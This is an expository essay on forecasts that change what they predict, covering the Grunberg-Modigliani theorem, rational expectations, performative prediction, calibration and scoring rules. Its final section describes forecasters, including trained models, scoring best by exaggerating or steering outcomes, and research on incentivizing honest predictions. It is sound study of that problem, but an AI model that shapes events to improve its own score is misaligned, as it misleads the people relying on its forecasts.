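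Perdomo shows that a forecaster who may choose forecasts at random needs only bounded outcomes, not continuity. In the example of the underdog voters, where no single forecast was correct, the forecaster could publish a figure just above 50 with probability 70 percent and one just below 50 with probability 30 percent. The average forecast is about 50, and A's average share is 0.7 × 47 + 0.3 × 57 = 50. The forecasts are right on average, but each one is wrong by 3 or 7 points, so this is a much weaker success than the one Grunberg and Modigliani had in mind.

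Boundedness is easier to satisfy. Without it, there may be no correct forecast even if R is continuous. For example, if sellers always ask for one pound more than the published forecast and always get it, every forecast is a pound too low. In practice, buyers have limited money, which sets an upper bound on the price.

In a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education*, the physicist and mathematician John Barrow called Simon's argument invalid and wrote that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". The Norwegian mathematician Karl Egil Aubert had already accused Simon of using continuous variables illegitimately.

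Nobody can cast half a vote, but this objection need not matter much when the electorate is large. Suppose there are a million voters, and adding one vote to the forecast never changes the result by more than one vote. The gap between result and forecast then changes by at most two votes at each step. The gap is zero or above when the forecast is zero votes, and zero or below when the forecast is a million, so some forecast in that range must be correct to within one vote. The objection succeeds if a large group changes sides at the same figure, as the 10 percent did, or if the forecaster may only name the winner. Whether voters change sides together like that is an empirical question.

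### What mathematics can prove about an election

Aubert objected more broadly that mathematics alone cannot establish facts, even facts about what is possible. He also thought the proof was redundant, because experience already shows that public election forecasts can come true.

The first point is correct but doesn't damage the theorem, which shows only that a correct public forecast exists if voters react continuously. Morgenstern's followers had argued that people's reactions *necessarily* falsify a public forecast, and one consistent counterexample is enough to refute that. According to the passage Rochberg quotes from their conclusion, Grunberg and Modigliani claimed no more than this. They assumed that a correct sealed forecast is possible and said that their argument had no bearing on whether it is.

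The proof is still needed even though some public forecasts have come true. A poll may have come true because hardly anyone reacted to it, in which case the public forecast was the same as a sealed one would have been. Such a success gives no information about elections in which many voters react.

Aubert (1984), in *Spurious Mathematical Modelling*, complained more generally that social scientists borrow the prestige of mathematics, and that citing a deep theorem is an effective way to silence a colleague. The complaint has some merit here. An election with two candidates has only one share to forecast, so the change-of-sign argument is enough, and using Brouwer's theorem makes the result sound deeper than it is.

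### What the forecaster has to know

A proof that a correct forecast exists does not necessarily show how to find it. Brouwer founded intuitionism, which demands constructive proofs in mathematics, but his proof of the fixed-point theorem is not constructive, as Lipton notes in *Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem is Unstable* (2009). In *Variations on the Theme of Conning in Mathematical Economics* (2007), Velupillai criticizes economists for relying on such theorems.

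A more practical difficulty is that the forecaster has to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. The table shows what happens in the crop market when farmers put different weights on the forecast and the rest on their old expectation of 8.

| Weight farmers give the forecast | Correct public forecast | Price if the forecaster publishes 6.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.00 | 6.00 |
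| 25% | 6.22 | 6.17 |
| 50% | 6.40 | 6.33 |
| 75% | 6.55 | 6.50 |
| 100% | 6.67 | 6.67 |

A forecaster who wrongly assumes that farmers believe everything will publish 6.67, which is too high by up to 0.67. The error is moderate because farmers in this market react moderately.

Credibility can also change from one forecast to the next. *Social Predictions, Institutional Design and Prestige Loops* is about the work of the sociologist Richard Henshel, who described a "prestige loop" in which accurate predictions raise a forecaster's standing and make later predictions more influential. In the crop market, a forecaster who correctly publishes 6.4 may win the farmers' trust, which would make the formula that gave 6.4 out of date. Henshel later published a social-psychological critique of the theorem, *The Grunberg/Modigliani and Simon possibility theorem* (1995).

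Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social forecasting are the ones that exist even when a forecast stays sealed. This seems too optimistic, because a public forecaster also needs to know, before publishing a number, what farmers would do after reading it.

However, a public forecast can be easier to make because it can require less information. To make the sealed forecast of 6, the forecaster must know that farmers expect 8, which may be hard to find out. The public forecast of 6.67 does not require this knowledge, because farmers who fully believe it discard their old expectation, whatever it was.

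A correct forecast may still be a bad one to publish. A prediction that the bank in Merton's parable will fail becomes correct once depositors read it, and it ruins them. Perdomo proves that forecasts can match the resulting outcomes in every respect a test could check and still explain none of the variation in those outcomes.

### Forecasts that give away information

The forecasts discussed so far tell readers nothing beyond the forecast itself. But a forecaster who uses a lot of data will publish different numbers in different circumstances, and readers may be able to infer the circumstances from the number. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied public forecasts in a model of exchange under uncertainty and showed that, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

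In a simple example, northern brewers need extra barley after a wet summer, and southern brewers need it after a dry one. Wet and dry summers are equally common, but only the northern brewers know which kind of summer the barley fields have had. Everyone must order before seeing the price.

- If the southern brewers don't know about the weather, they order the same amount either way. The price is 6 after a wet summer, when the northern brewers want more, and 4 after a dry one.
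- If the southern brewers do know, their extra orders after a dry summer match the northern brewers' extra orders after a wet one. The price is 5 either way.

Suppose a forecaster who knows the weather publishes a price before the orders go in, and the brewers understand how the forecaster works. If the forecaster publishes one number after wet summers and another after dry ones, the southern brewers can infer the weather. The price is then 5 either way, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. If the forecaster always publishes the same number, the southern brewers learn nothing about the weather and the price is 6 or 4, so the forecast is wrong at least half the time. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can publish 5 every year and be right on average.

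The 1954 theorem doesn't apply here because a tiny change in the published forecasts can make the reaction jump. Publishing 5.01 after wet summers and 4.99 after dry ones reveals the weather as clearly as publishing 6 and 4, but publishing 5 every time hides it, and the price then moves by a whole unit.

However, the example depends on a coincidence. If the southern brewers' extra orders were slightly larger than the northern ones, the prices once everybody was informed might be 4.9 after a wet summer and 5.1 after a dry one. The forecaster could publish those two numbers, which would reveal the weather and also be correct. *The Existence of Rational Expectations Equilibrium* (Allen and Jordan, 1998) presents a counterexample in which no consistent set of expectations exists, but it also reviews results on *generic* existence, meaning existence in all but exceptional cases.

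### Forecasts repeated year after year

Many forecasters publish every season, and last year's result then affects what people expect this year. Kurt Rothschild studied this in 1964 with the cobweb model, a standard account of crop prices in which farmers plant according to past prices. According to Palacio-Vera, he found that if the public forecast is perfect and the market is stable, the price swings less and less around its equilibrium until it settles there. If the forecast is imperfect and farmers believe it even partly, the price never reaches equilibrium.

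The crop market gives the same results. Suppose farmers give half weight to the forecast and half to last year's price, which was 8. The forecasts that come true when published are 6.4 in the first year, then 6.72, 6.66 and 6.67. If the forecaster instead publishes 6 every year, the price goes to 6.5, 6.88, 6.78 and then settles at 6.8. The forecast is wrong every year and keeps the price from settling at 6.67. This doesn't contradict Grunberg and Modigliani, since a correct forecast was available each year, but the consequences of missing it are greater than their single-season model suggests.

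Palacio-Vera is more hopeful about forecasters who don't know how far people will believe them. In his model, people revise their expectations by a fraction α of each error, and the result depends on the mix of hermits, who go against the crowd they expect, and trackers, who go along with it.

Suppose everybody is a hermit deciding whether to visit a park, and the percentage who go is 120 minus the percentage people expect. The resting point, where expected and actual attendance match, is 60 percent. If people expect 50 percent, 70 percent go. If they then correct the whole error (α = 1), they expect 70 next time and only 50 percent go, so attendance alternates between 70 and 50 forever. If they correct four fifths of each error, attendance runs 70, 54, 63.6, 57.8 and approaches 60. With equal numbers of hermits and trackers, their reactions cancel out and the group settles after one round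 of revision. A forecaster who announces the resting point will therefore be right eventually in nearly all groups with a substantial share of hermits, even if people doubted the forecast at first.

A forecast of this Sunday's attendance is wrong if Sunday's turnout differs from it, even if attendance eventually reaches the predicted level by autumn. Palacio-Vera acknowledges that the resting point may shift before the group reaches it. The model also assumes that people's costs and benefits are linear, with no threshold effects.

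A group made up entirely of trackers has no resting point of its own, because whatever its members expect on average is what happens. Their expectations may shift without warning, so a sealed forecast is generally impossible. Any public forecast will come true if everyone believes it. Palacio-Vera concludes that a public forecast cannot be correct if people only partly believe it. In his example, a forecaster publicly announces 7/8 but knows that the result will be half the announced figure, and so correctly predicts 7/16 in private.

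This conclusion is too strong. If trackers weight the forecast and their prior expectation equally, the forecaster can announce that expectation and it will come true. The forecaster would have to know what the expectation is, but a correct public forecast does exist, as it must whenever the conditions of the 1954 theorem hold.

### Rational expectations

Rules that assume people correct part of each forecasting error were common in economics until the economist John Muth attacked them in 1961. According to *Change and Rationality in Macroeconomics and Finance*, he argued that they "do not assume enough rationality", because people also use their understanding of how the economy works. Farmers in the crop market who expect last year's price to repeat will expect 8 and get 6, then expect 6 and get 7, then expect 7 and get 6.5. Their forecasts are alternately too high and too low, so a farmer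 who noticed the pattern could predict better.

Muth proposed that people's expectations are, on average, the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory, and he called such expectations *rational*. In the crop market, this means that farmers expect a price of 6.67, the only price that is correct if they expect it. Because the model assumes that farmers already expect this fixed point, no forecaster has to announce it. *The Existence of Rational Expectations Equilibrium* notes that Muth cited Grunberg and Modigliani but did not need Brouwer's theorem, because he worked with models whose answer can be calculated directly, as with p = 10 − 0.5p.

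Muth concluded that a public prediction will have no substantial effect on the economy unless it rests on inside information. If farmers already expect a price of 6.67, they learn nothing from a forecast of 6.67, and the public and sealed forecasts are the same. If the forecaster knows about a coming drought and the farmers don't, the forecast can still change their plans.

His claim allows farmers to expect different prices. If half expect 5.67 and half expect 7.67, the average expectation is still 6.67. The actual price is also 6.67, provided that each farmer's planting rises linearly with the expected price and that the optimists and pessimists have similar farms. Glasner (2016), in *Making Sense of Rational Expectations*, considers these conditions about as restrictive as assuming that everyone agrees.

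Glasner's main criticism is that a model can identify self-fulfilling expectations without showing that anybody holds them. He considers it reasonable to assume that people do in markets dominated by knowledgeable specialists, but "horrible" to assume it for economies in distress or upheaval. His later post *Hayek and Rational Expectations* (2017) points out that Hayek had conceded as early as 1937 that economists had no theory of how correct expectations come about. DeCanio's *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience* (1979) similarly found the literature "strangely vague" about how people could reach the expectations it attributed to them. Muth had assumed that competition would favour producers who forecast well, but DeCanio replied that this depends on how costly and difficult it is to forecast well.

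Whether prices converge to the rational expectation also depends on the market. When farmers expect last year's price, prices in the first crop market converge to the rational expectation of 6.67. In the market where the price is 15 minus 1.5 times the expected price, the rational expectation is 6, but prices eventually alternate between 0 and 15 if farmers form expectations the same way.

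## Forecasting models that change their own data

Farmers who expect last year's price to repeat are fitting a very simple model to data that their own expectations helped to produce. A bank does something similar when it trains a statistical model on past loans, uses it to set interest rates, and then retrains it on the new repayment records. If the model predicts a high risk of default for an applicant, the bank charges more interest, and the larger payments make default more likely. The new records therefore depend partly on the model the bank was using.

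*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) named this situation and gave it a mathematical framework. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence that performs an act instead of describing one, such as "I apologize". *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and dates it to 2020, when *Performative Prediction* first appeared.

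### Stable and optimal models

A predictive model turns facts about a case, called features, into a forecast. Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and z stands for the features and outcome of a single case. The *loss* ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on case z. A common choice is the squared difference between forecast and outcome.

The *distribution map* D takes a model's parameters θ and returns D(θ), the probability distribution of the data after the model is deployed. It is the counterpart of the response function R, which returns a single number. Because D(θ) is a full distribution, it can include changes in the features as well as in the outcomes. For example, applicants who learn that a bank counts open credit lines may close some of theirs.

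The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that it produces itself:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here E means the average. Two different models now have a claim to be the best:

- A *performatively stable* model θ_S minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)] over all θ, with z drawn from D(θ_S).
- A *performatively optimal* model θ_O minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)] over all θ, with z drawn from D(θ).

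We can test whether θ_S is stable by deploying it, collecting the data and checking whether any other model would fit those data better. Testing whether it is optimal requires working out how well each other model would perform on the data that its own deployment would produce.

A small example, adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, shows that the two can differ. A bank divides its borrowers into a risky group and a safe group of equal size. If the bank ignored its forecasts when setting interest rates, 70 percent of the risky group and 30 percent of the safe group would default. But it charges the risky group more and the safe group less. The risky group's default rate rises by one percentage point for every five points by which the bank's forecast for that group exceeds 50 percent. The safe group's default rate falls by one point for every five points by which its forecast is below 50 percent.

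| Model | Forecast for risky group | Actual default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model's forecasts are true after the bank has acted on them, so it corresponds to a fixed point. The optimal model exaggerates by more than six points but still has the lowest loss, because the exaggeration pushes the two groups further apart and outcomes closer to certain are easier to predict. A forecaster who minimizes performative risk may therefore prefer a false forecast to a true one.

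### Retraining until nothing changes

The usual way to deal with changing data is to retrain, which means replacing the model with the one that best fits the data collected under the last model. Retraining leaves a stable model unchanged, but it may never reach one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

ε < γ/β

The three symbols have these meanings:

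- ε is the *sensitivity* of the data to the model. If the model's parameters change by one unit, the distribution of cases moves by at most ε units. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance by which we would have to move cases to turn one into the other.
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. If γ is large, the data single out one best model clearly.
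- β measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change. If β is large, a small change in the data can have a large effect on which model is best.

If the model is a single forecast of an average and the loss is squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition becomes ε < 1, which means that a one-point change in the forecast must move the outcome by less than one point.

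In *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2025), Fybish and Susnjak describe models that forecast which patients will be readmitted to hospital soon after going home. A high forecast prompts follow-up care, which prevents some readmissions. Suppose a hospital forecasts a readmission rate of θ for one group of patients, and the actual rate is 0.9 − 0.8θ. At a second hospital, where follow-up care responds more strongly to the forecast, the actual rate is 1.1 − 1.2θ. A forecast of 0.5 is stable at both hospitals because it produces an actual rate of 0.5.

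| Times retrained | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.93 |

At the first hospital, each retraining shrinks the forecast's distance from the stable point of 0.5 by a fifth, so the forecasts settle there. The theorem guarantees a forecast within 0.01 of the stable point after 15 rounds, and here it takes 14. At the second hospital, the forecast starts closer to the stable point but swings a fifth further away with each retraining, until it alternates between 0 and 1.

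The second hospital could solve its problem by forecasting the average of all the rates it has observed, instead of only the latest one. Its forecasts would then run 0.60, 0.38, 0.51, 0.503 and 0.501. The old observations damp the swings, much as correcting only part of each error did for the park visitors.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that if a forecaster runs a learning procedure for T rounds and then picks one of its T models at random for each use, the mixture is stable to within the procedure's *regret* divided by T. Regret is the amount by which the procedure's total loss exceeds that of the best single model chosen with hindsight. For many standard procedures, regret divided by T shrinks towards zero as T grows. The result holds for any distribution map, however abruptly people react.

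Mixing models also avoids the computational problem of finding a single stable model. The second hospital could solve this problem by repeatedly halving an interval, because it has only one number to find. For models with many parameters, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that the problem is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game, a task they class as intractable. It becomes this hard just past the threshold at which retraining stops working, even if the loss is quadratic and the data shift in proportion to the parameters.

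The conditions on the loss matter as much as the one on people's reactions. In ordinary machine learning, a sharply curved loss mainly speeds up training. Perdomo and colleagues show that without that curvature, retraining can fail however weak the feedback is. Suppose the loss is θ times the outcome, where θ is between −1 and 1 and the outcome has the same sign as the deployed θ. The best θ is −1 if the outcome is even slightly positive, and 1 if it is even slightly negative. Retraining therefore flips between −1 and 1 forever, although 0 is stable.

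Retraining can become even less predictable when forecasters compete. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) study several forecasters who predict the same outcome and update their models separately. The forecasters can all reach a stable and optimal state if they update cautiously, but updating too fast can make their forecasts chaotic in the mathematical sense.

### When the stable model is the worst one

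Perdomo and colleagues also proved that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the most that the loss can change when the data change by one unit. When this bound is small, a forecaster who retrains until the model stops changing should end up with a nearly optimal one. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic showed in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that the bound can be too loose to guarantee anything, and that retraining can lead to the worst model available.

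A bus company can illustrate their abstract counterexample. The company forecasts demand θ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and runs exactly enough buses to meet that forecast. Frequent buses attract passengers, so the actual demand z is 0.8θ. The company's loss is θ²/2 − θz, the cost of the buses minus the income from passengers.

Suppose the company starts with a full timetable, θ = 1. Demand is 0.8 and the profit is 0.30. Its analysts notice that they overestimated demand, so the company cuts the timetable to 0.8, the best level for a demand of 0.8. Demand then falls to 0.64, the company cuts again, and the profit shrinks from 0.30 to 0.19 to 0.12. In the end the company forecasts no demand and runs no buses. The forecast is correct and the model is stable, but the profit is zero, the lowest that any forecast in the range would have given.

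Each cut was the right response to the latest data. We can rewrite the loss as (θ − z)²/2 − z²/2, which is a penalty for forecasting demand wrongly minus a reward for high demand. Retraining can reduce only the penalty, because it treats z as given even though the forecast determines z.

When ε is between γ/2β and γ/β (here, between 0.5 and 1), retraining reliably converges, but in this example it converges to the worst model. If demand were only 0.4θ, running no buses would be the best choice. The bound of 2Lε/γ doesn't help the company, because it equals 1.6 and the scale is only 1 unit long.

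Miller and colleagues compare stable models to an echo chamber, where people hear their own opinions repeated and find them convincing. As a remedy, they propose that the forecaster first estimate the distribution map, for example by trying several timetables and recording demand, and then calculate which model would do best given that map. This method needs more information than retraining because the forecaster has to work out the effects of models that nobody has deployed.

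An optimal model can still be very harmful if its loss measures only accuracy. Fybish and Susnjak discuss models that forecast whether a patient will die. Doctors may respond to a high forecast by withdrawing life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. Suppose the death rate in some group is 1.2θ − 0.1, limited to between 0 and 1, where θ is the forecast. If the hospital starts with a forecast of 0.6 and keeps retraining, the forecasts rise to 0.62, 0.64 and 0.67, and reach 1 after nine rounds. If it starts with 0.4, they fall to 0. Both final models are stable and always correct, but everybody in the group dies under the first and nobody does under the second. Squared error is zero for both, so the hospital has to include the value of survival in the loss.

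### Calibrated forecasts of a contrary runner

Retraining can't settle if no single forecast is stable. Suppose a fitness app shows a user the probability that she will go running that day, and she runs only if the figure is below 0.5. If the app forecasts 0, she runs. If the developers retrain it on that result, it forecasts 1, and she stays at home. The best single forecast is 0.5, but she never runs when she sees it, so it is always off by 0.5. This is one of the examples Perdomo and colleagues use to show why they need a condition on D.

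Such jumps also occur when nobody is trying to prove the forecast wrong. Perdomo's 2025 paper gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of success is below a fixed threshold. Two students with almost the same forecast may then be treated very differently.

Perdomo proves that a forecaster who may choose forecasts at random can always achieve a form of *calibration*, which is agreement between the stated probabilities and the frequencies that follow. His definition uses a collection of tests. Each test c assigns a weight c(x, p) to a case with features x and published forecast p. The forecaster passes if the weighted errors average out to nearly zero:

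|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ a small tolerance, for every test c in the collection

If the only test gives every case a weight of 1, the forecasts have to be right on average, like the random forecasts for the underdog voters. The app can pass this test by alternating between forecasts of 1 and 0. The user runs on exactly the days when the app forecasts 0, so the average forecast and the average outcome are both one half, although every forecast is completely wrong. Adding tests makes the requirement stricter. For instance, the app would fail a test that weights each case by its forecast p, because that test counts the errors at 1 and ignores those at 0.

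The proof turns the problem into a seemingly harder one that statisticians have long studied, a game in which a forecaster announces a probability in each round and an opponent sees it before choosing the outcome. Some forecasting algorithms pass every test in a large collection over many rounds, whatever the opponent does. People who react to a forecast also see it before they act, so they count as such an opponent, though usually a much less hostile one. After playing n rounds against them, the forecaster keeps all n forecasting rules and picks one at random for each new case.

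Random forecasts need no continuity assumption because the opponent in the game may react in any way. The method also needs only a practical amount of data. For 100 tests whose weights lie between −1 and 1 and vary continuously with the forecast, a million rounds are enough to bring the average weighted error below about 0.02 on every test, with 95 percent confidence.

One of the algorithms, K29, shows how this is possible. For each forecast p it might publish, it adds up the errors of its past forecasts, giving more weight to those made in similar circumstances. If the total is positive at p = 0 and negative at p = 1, it publishes a p at which the total is zero. Otherwise, it publishes 0 or 1, whichever ensures that the next error can't add to the total. The 1954 theorem relies on the same change-of-sign argument, but here the forecaster designs the continuous function, so the subject's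 response to the forecast doesn't have to be continuous.

Against the runner, a forecaster can mix forecasts of 49 and 51 percent, each with probability one half. She runs whenever she sees 49 percent and never when she sees 51. The average forecast is 50 percent and she runs on half of all days. For any test c, the average weighted error is

½ × 0.51 × [c(0.49) − c(0.51)]

A smooth test gives nearly the same weight to 0.49 and 0.51, so the result is close to zero. With a weight of p, it is about −0.005. The forecaster can bring the result of any smooth test as close to zero as desired by moving the two forecasts closer together. But each forecast is wrong by 0.51, and the average squared error is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 a statistician would get by guessing one half for every day in the record.

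A test exposes the problem if its weight jumps between the two forecasts. For example, if forecasts below one half get a weight of 1 and the rest get 0, the average weighted error is 0.255. An auditor can also find the problem just by sorting the days by the exact figure the app displayed, since the user ran on all of the 49 percent days and none of the 51 percent days. Grouping all forecasts between 45 and 55 percent together hides the problem.

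Unlike Holmes, who had to hide the result of his draw from Moriarty, the app can show the runner the figure it has drawn, because smooth calibration requires much less than a correct forecast of what she will do. No public forecast of a single probability can achieve a squared error below 0.25 against her, so calibration isn't the cause of the failure here.

Perdomo's own example is more troubling because a much better forecast is available. The event has probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most one half, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. Again no single forecast is exactly right, but every forecast is within one percentage point of the resulting probability. A forecaster who randomizes between one half and a number very slightly above it passes every smooth test, and the discrepancy is only 0.01 even on the harshest discontinuous test. But the event is then practically a coin toss,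 and the forecasts explain none of the variance in the outcomes. If the forecaster had published 0, the event would have happened one time in a hundred, and the expected squared error would have been 0.01 instead of 0.25.

The forecaster therefore made the event as unpredictable as possible and then described it accurately. Someone who saw only the forecasts and outcomes might conclude that the event was random and unaffected by the forecasts.

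Perdomo also proves that, for events that either happen or don't, forecasts that pass a suitable set of tests are performatively stable, meaning that no rule in a chosen set of alternatives would have done better on the outcomes that followed. Calibration therefore leads to stability, but this stability has the weakness that Miller and colleagues identified.

### Learning from people who have already reacted

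Most of the results so far assume that the forecaster sees the whole distribution that follows each deployment. In practice, forecasters see only samples, and two 2026 papers examine what difference that makes.

In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model that has changed how the people in its sample behave will still predict well for other people. Their example is a company that tests a routing app on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. In the worst case, the test drivers trust the app and fulfil its forecasts, while everyone else acts in ways that make the forecasts wrong, so the app looks accurate in the test and fails after release. The paper's upper bounds on the model's error grow with the share of people in the sample who react, so the guarantee for everyone else weakens as the model changes more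 of the people it learns from.

An analysis of German employment records illustrates the size of the effect. In a sample of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs, 1,816 had at least one changed entry 14 days later. If those changes were reactions to a model's forecasts, the model's loss on the whole population could exceed its loss on the sample by up to 0.30. The three percent of people whose entries changed account for 0.29 of this, and ordinary sampling error accounts for 0.01. The possible gap is large, since predicting a probability of one half for everyone gives a loss of 0.69 on the same scale. But it is a worst case, and the records don't show that forecasts caused the changes.

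They advise releasing the first model, trained before anyone reacted, and using the later samples to estimate how many people will react to it. This protects the guarantee about new people but gives up any improvement that retraining might have brought by moving towards a stable model.

Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, deal with uncertainty in the model itself. When a hospital retrains on a sample, its estimate contains some random error. That error affects the next forecast, which affects the next sample, so part of it carries over. For a single figure, the rule is

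new variance = (slope of the response)² × old variance + variance from the latest sample

At the first hospital above, the slope is −0.8. If each sample contributes the same variance, the total variance settles at 1/(1 − 0.64), or about 2.8, times that amount. An analyst who accounts only for the latest sample's variance will report a 95 percent confidence interval that contains the right value about 76 percent of the time.

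Gao and colleagues tested their correction in a simulated loan market, where higher interest rates drive away safer borrowers. With strong feedback and 10,000 borrowers per round, a standard 95 percent interval from the first round of training contained the stable value in 4 percent of trials, because the first round estimates a different quantity. After 20 rounds, intervals calculated without accounting for error inherited from earlier rounds contained their intended target 89 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for corrected intervals. When the feedback was weak, the correction made almost no difference.

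The method was also applied to a program that decides whether a small language model should answer a question in a fast or a slow mode. The program tries five answers, scores them, and learns to prefer the mode that produced the best answer. Because it chooses which modes to try, it partly determines its own training data. The interval from the first round was again unreliable, containing the stable value 85 percent of the time, but the inherited error was negligible.

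### What the distribution map leaves out

A distribution map records what people do in response to each model, but not what they are trying to achieve. A man who wants to run regularly and treats a low forecast as a warning has the same map as the contrary runner, because both run only when the figure is below one half. The app should therefore treat them identically. But if the developers replaced the daily figure with a weekly message, "You will run three times this week," the contrary runner would run twice or four times, while the other man might be happy to run three times. The developers could not have found this difference in the data on daily figures.

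Perdomo and colleagues assume a fixed map from models to data distributions, so deploying the same model always produces the same distribution. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this as a lack of memory, since people react to each model as if it were the first. But people learn, like the patients Fybish and Susnjak mention, who discover that a high-risk label brings extra care and then exaggerate their symptoms. A hospital that deploys the same model before and after this discovery will get different data.

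Rodemann and colleagues use a version in which the next data distribution depends on the current one as well as on the model. This allows for habits and gradual learning, but not for people who plan around the forecaster. Suppose the residents of a quiet street drive along it very slowly for a month so that a navigation app will send traffic elsewhere. They are reacting to the model they expect the company to train next, not to the deployed one. If the company announces that it will stop retraining, they have no reason to continue, even though the deployed model is the same.

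One branch of the field, *strategic classification*, does start from goals. The forecaster derives the map from an assumption about what people want and what it costs them to change. Perdomo and colleagues simulate loan applicants who want a low predicted risk of default and can alter some features, such as their number of credit lines, at a cost that rises with the square of the change. Each applicant then shifts each of these features in proportion to the weight the model gives it. The bank can therefore work out that doubling the cost of a change would halve the shifts, which it could not have learned from a record of past reactions alone.

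The calculation is only as reliable as its assumption about applicants' goals. In the simulation, applicants care only about their score and the cost of changing their features, and those changes don't affect whether they repay. The model would not fit an applicant who closed a credit line to please the bank and then found the remaining debts easier to manage.

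## When the forecaster gains by steering the outcome

The loan applicants in that simulation change their behaviour to get a better score from the bank. Forecasters are scored too, as when an employer pays an analyst for accuracy or developers adjust a statistical model until its loss is low. Those whose forecasts affect events can gain by exaggerating, as the bank's optimal model did in the previous section.

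### Why honesty usually scores best

A *scoring rule* rewards or penalizes the forecaster based on the published probability and the outcome. The rule is *strictly proper* if a forecaster who believes an event has probability q can expect the best score only by reporting q. Squared error is one such rule, and it penalizes a 70 percent forecast by 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

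If the forecaster reports p and the event has probability q, the expected loss is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses this split to explain what goes wrong. The first part is the forecaster's error. The second is the variance of the outcome, which is largest for a coin toss and zero when the outcome is certain. A forecaster who can't affect the event can't change the second part, and so can reduce the loss only by reporting q.

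Now suppose that the forecast does affect the event, and that R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

| Published forecast | Resulting probability | Squared error of the forecast | Variance of the outcome | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Only a forecast of 60 percent matches the probability of the event once the forecast is announced. But the expected loss is 0.30 − 0.1p, where p is the forecast probability, so it keeps falling as the forecast rises above 60 percent. The forecaster gets the best expected score by announcing that the event is certain, even though that forecast is wrong one time in five.

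The logarithmic rule, which developers use to train language models, gives a forecaster an infinite penalty for calling an event certain if it doesn't happen. This reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. Under this rule, the best report in the example is about 82 percent, which makes the event 71 percent likely.

### How far a better rule can help

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem altogether. For any such rule, and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function whose only fixed point is that probability, but the forecaster scores better by reporting a different one. If the response function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report has zero probability of being a fixed point,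 unless it is an extreme such as 0 or 1.

The size of the error follows from a short formula. Let G(p) be the expected score of a true forecast of p. If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, then

p − R(p) = R′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p)

The left side is the error. On the right, R′ is how strongly the event responds to the forecast, G′ is how much the expected score improves as the event becomes more likely, and G″ is how heavily the rule penalizes a wrong report. For squared error, G′/G″ is p − ½, so the error is at most half the slope of R. The same limit holds when the best report is 0 or 1. In the example, the slope is 0.5, so the error can be at most 25 percentage points, and the actual error is 20.

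With two possible outcomes, a principal who knows a limit on the slope can make the error as small as desired by choosing a rule with G′(p) = e^(Kp). This works because G′/G″ is then 1/K for every p. With K = 50, the best report in the example is 62 percent, and the event becomes 61 percent likely.

The drawback of this rule is that its stakes are very uneven. It penalizes a small misreport about 4,000 times as heavily when the true probability is near two thirds as when it is near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars near one value and a few cents near the other. They prove that every rule with such a small error has stakes that vary exponentially. A model trained under such a rule might learn to predict well only where the stakes are high.

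With three or more outcomes, even this is impossible. The exponential rule works for a single probability between 0 and 1, but with three outcomes, two probabilities can vary independently. For any given strength of influence, every rule leaves some error, and as the influence weakens, the smallest achievable error shrinks only in proportion to it.

To estimate the typical error, Oesterheld and colleagues generated random linear response functions for five outcomes and found the best report under squared error for 948 of them. The distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities (the square root of the summed squared differences) averaged 0.10.

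### Two true forecasts of a bank run

A forecaster who publishes only fixed points may still have more than one to choose from. Suppose a newspaper forecasts whether depositors will start a run on a bank like the one in Merton's parable. Both "5 percent risk" and "95 percent risk" would be true once published. They are equally accurate, with an expected squared error of 0.0475 each, but the depositors would prefer the first.

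Other scoring rules do give the forecaster a reason to prefer one outcome, but that reason is unrelated to depositors. The exponential rule above gives a higher expected score to a true forecast of 95 percent than to a true forecast of 5 percent, and its mirror image does the reverse. Someone who picks a scoring rule for technical reasons may therefore unknowingly determine whether the bank survives.

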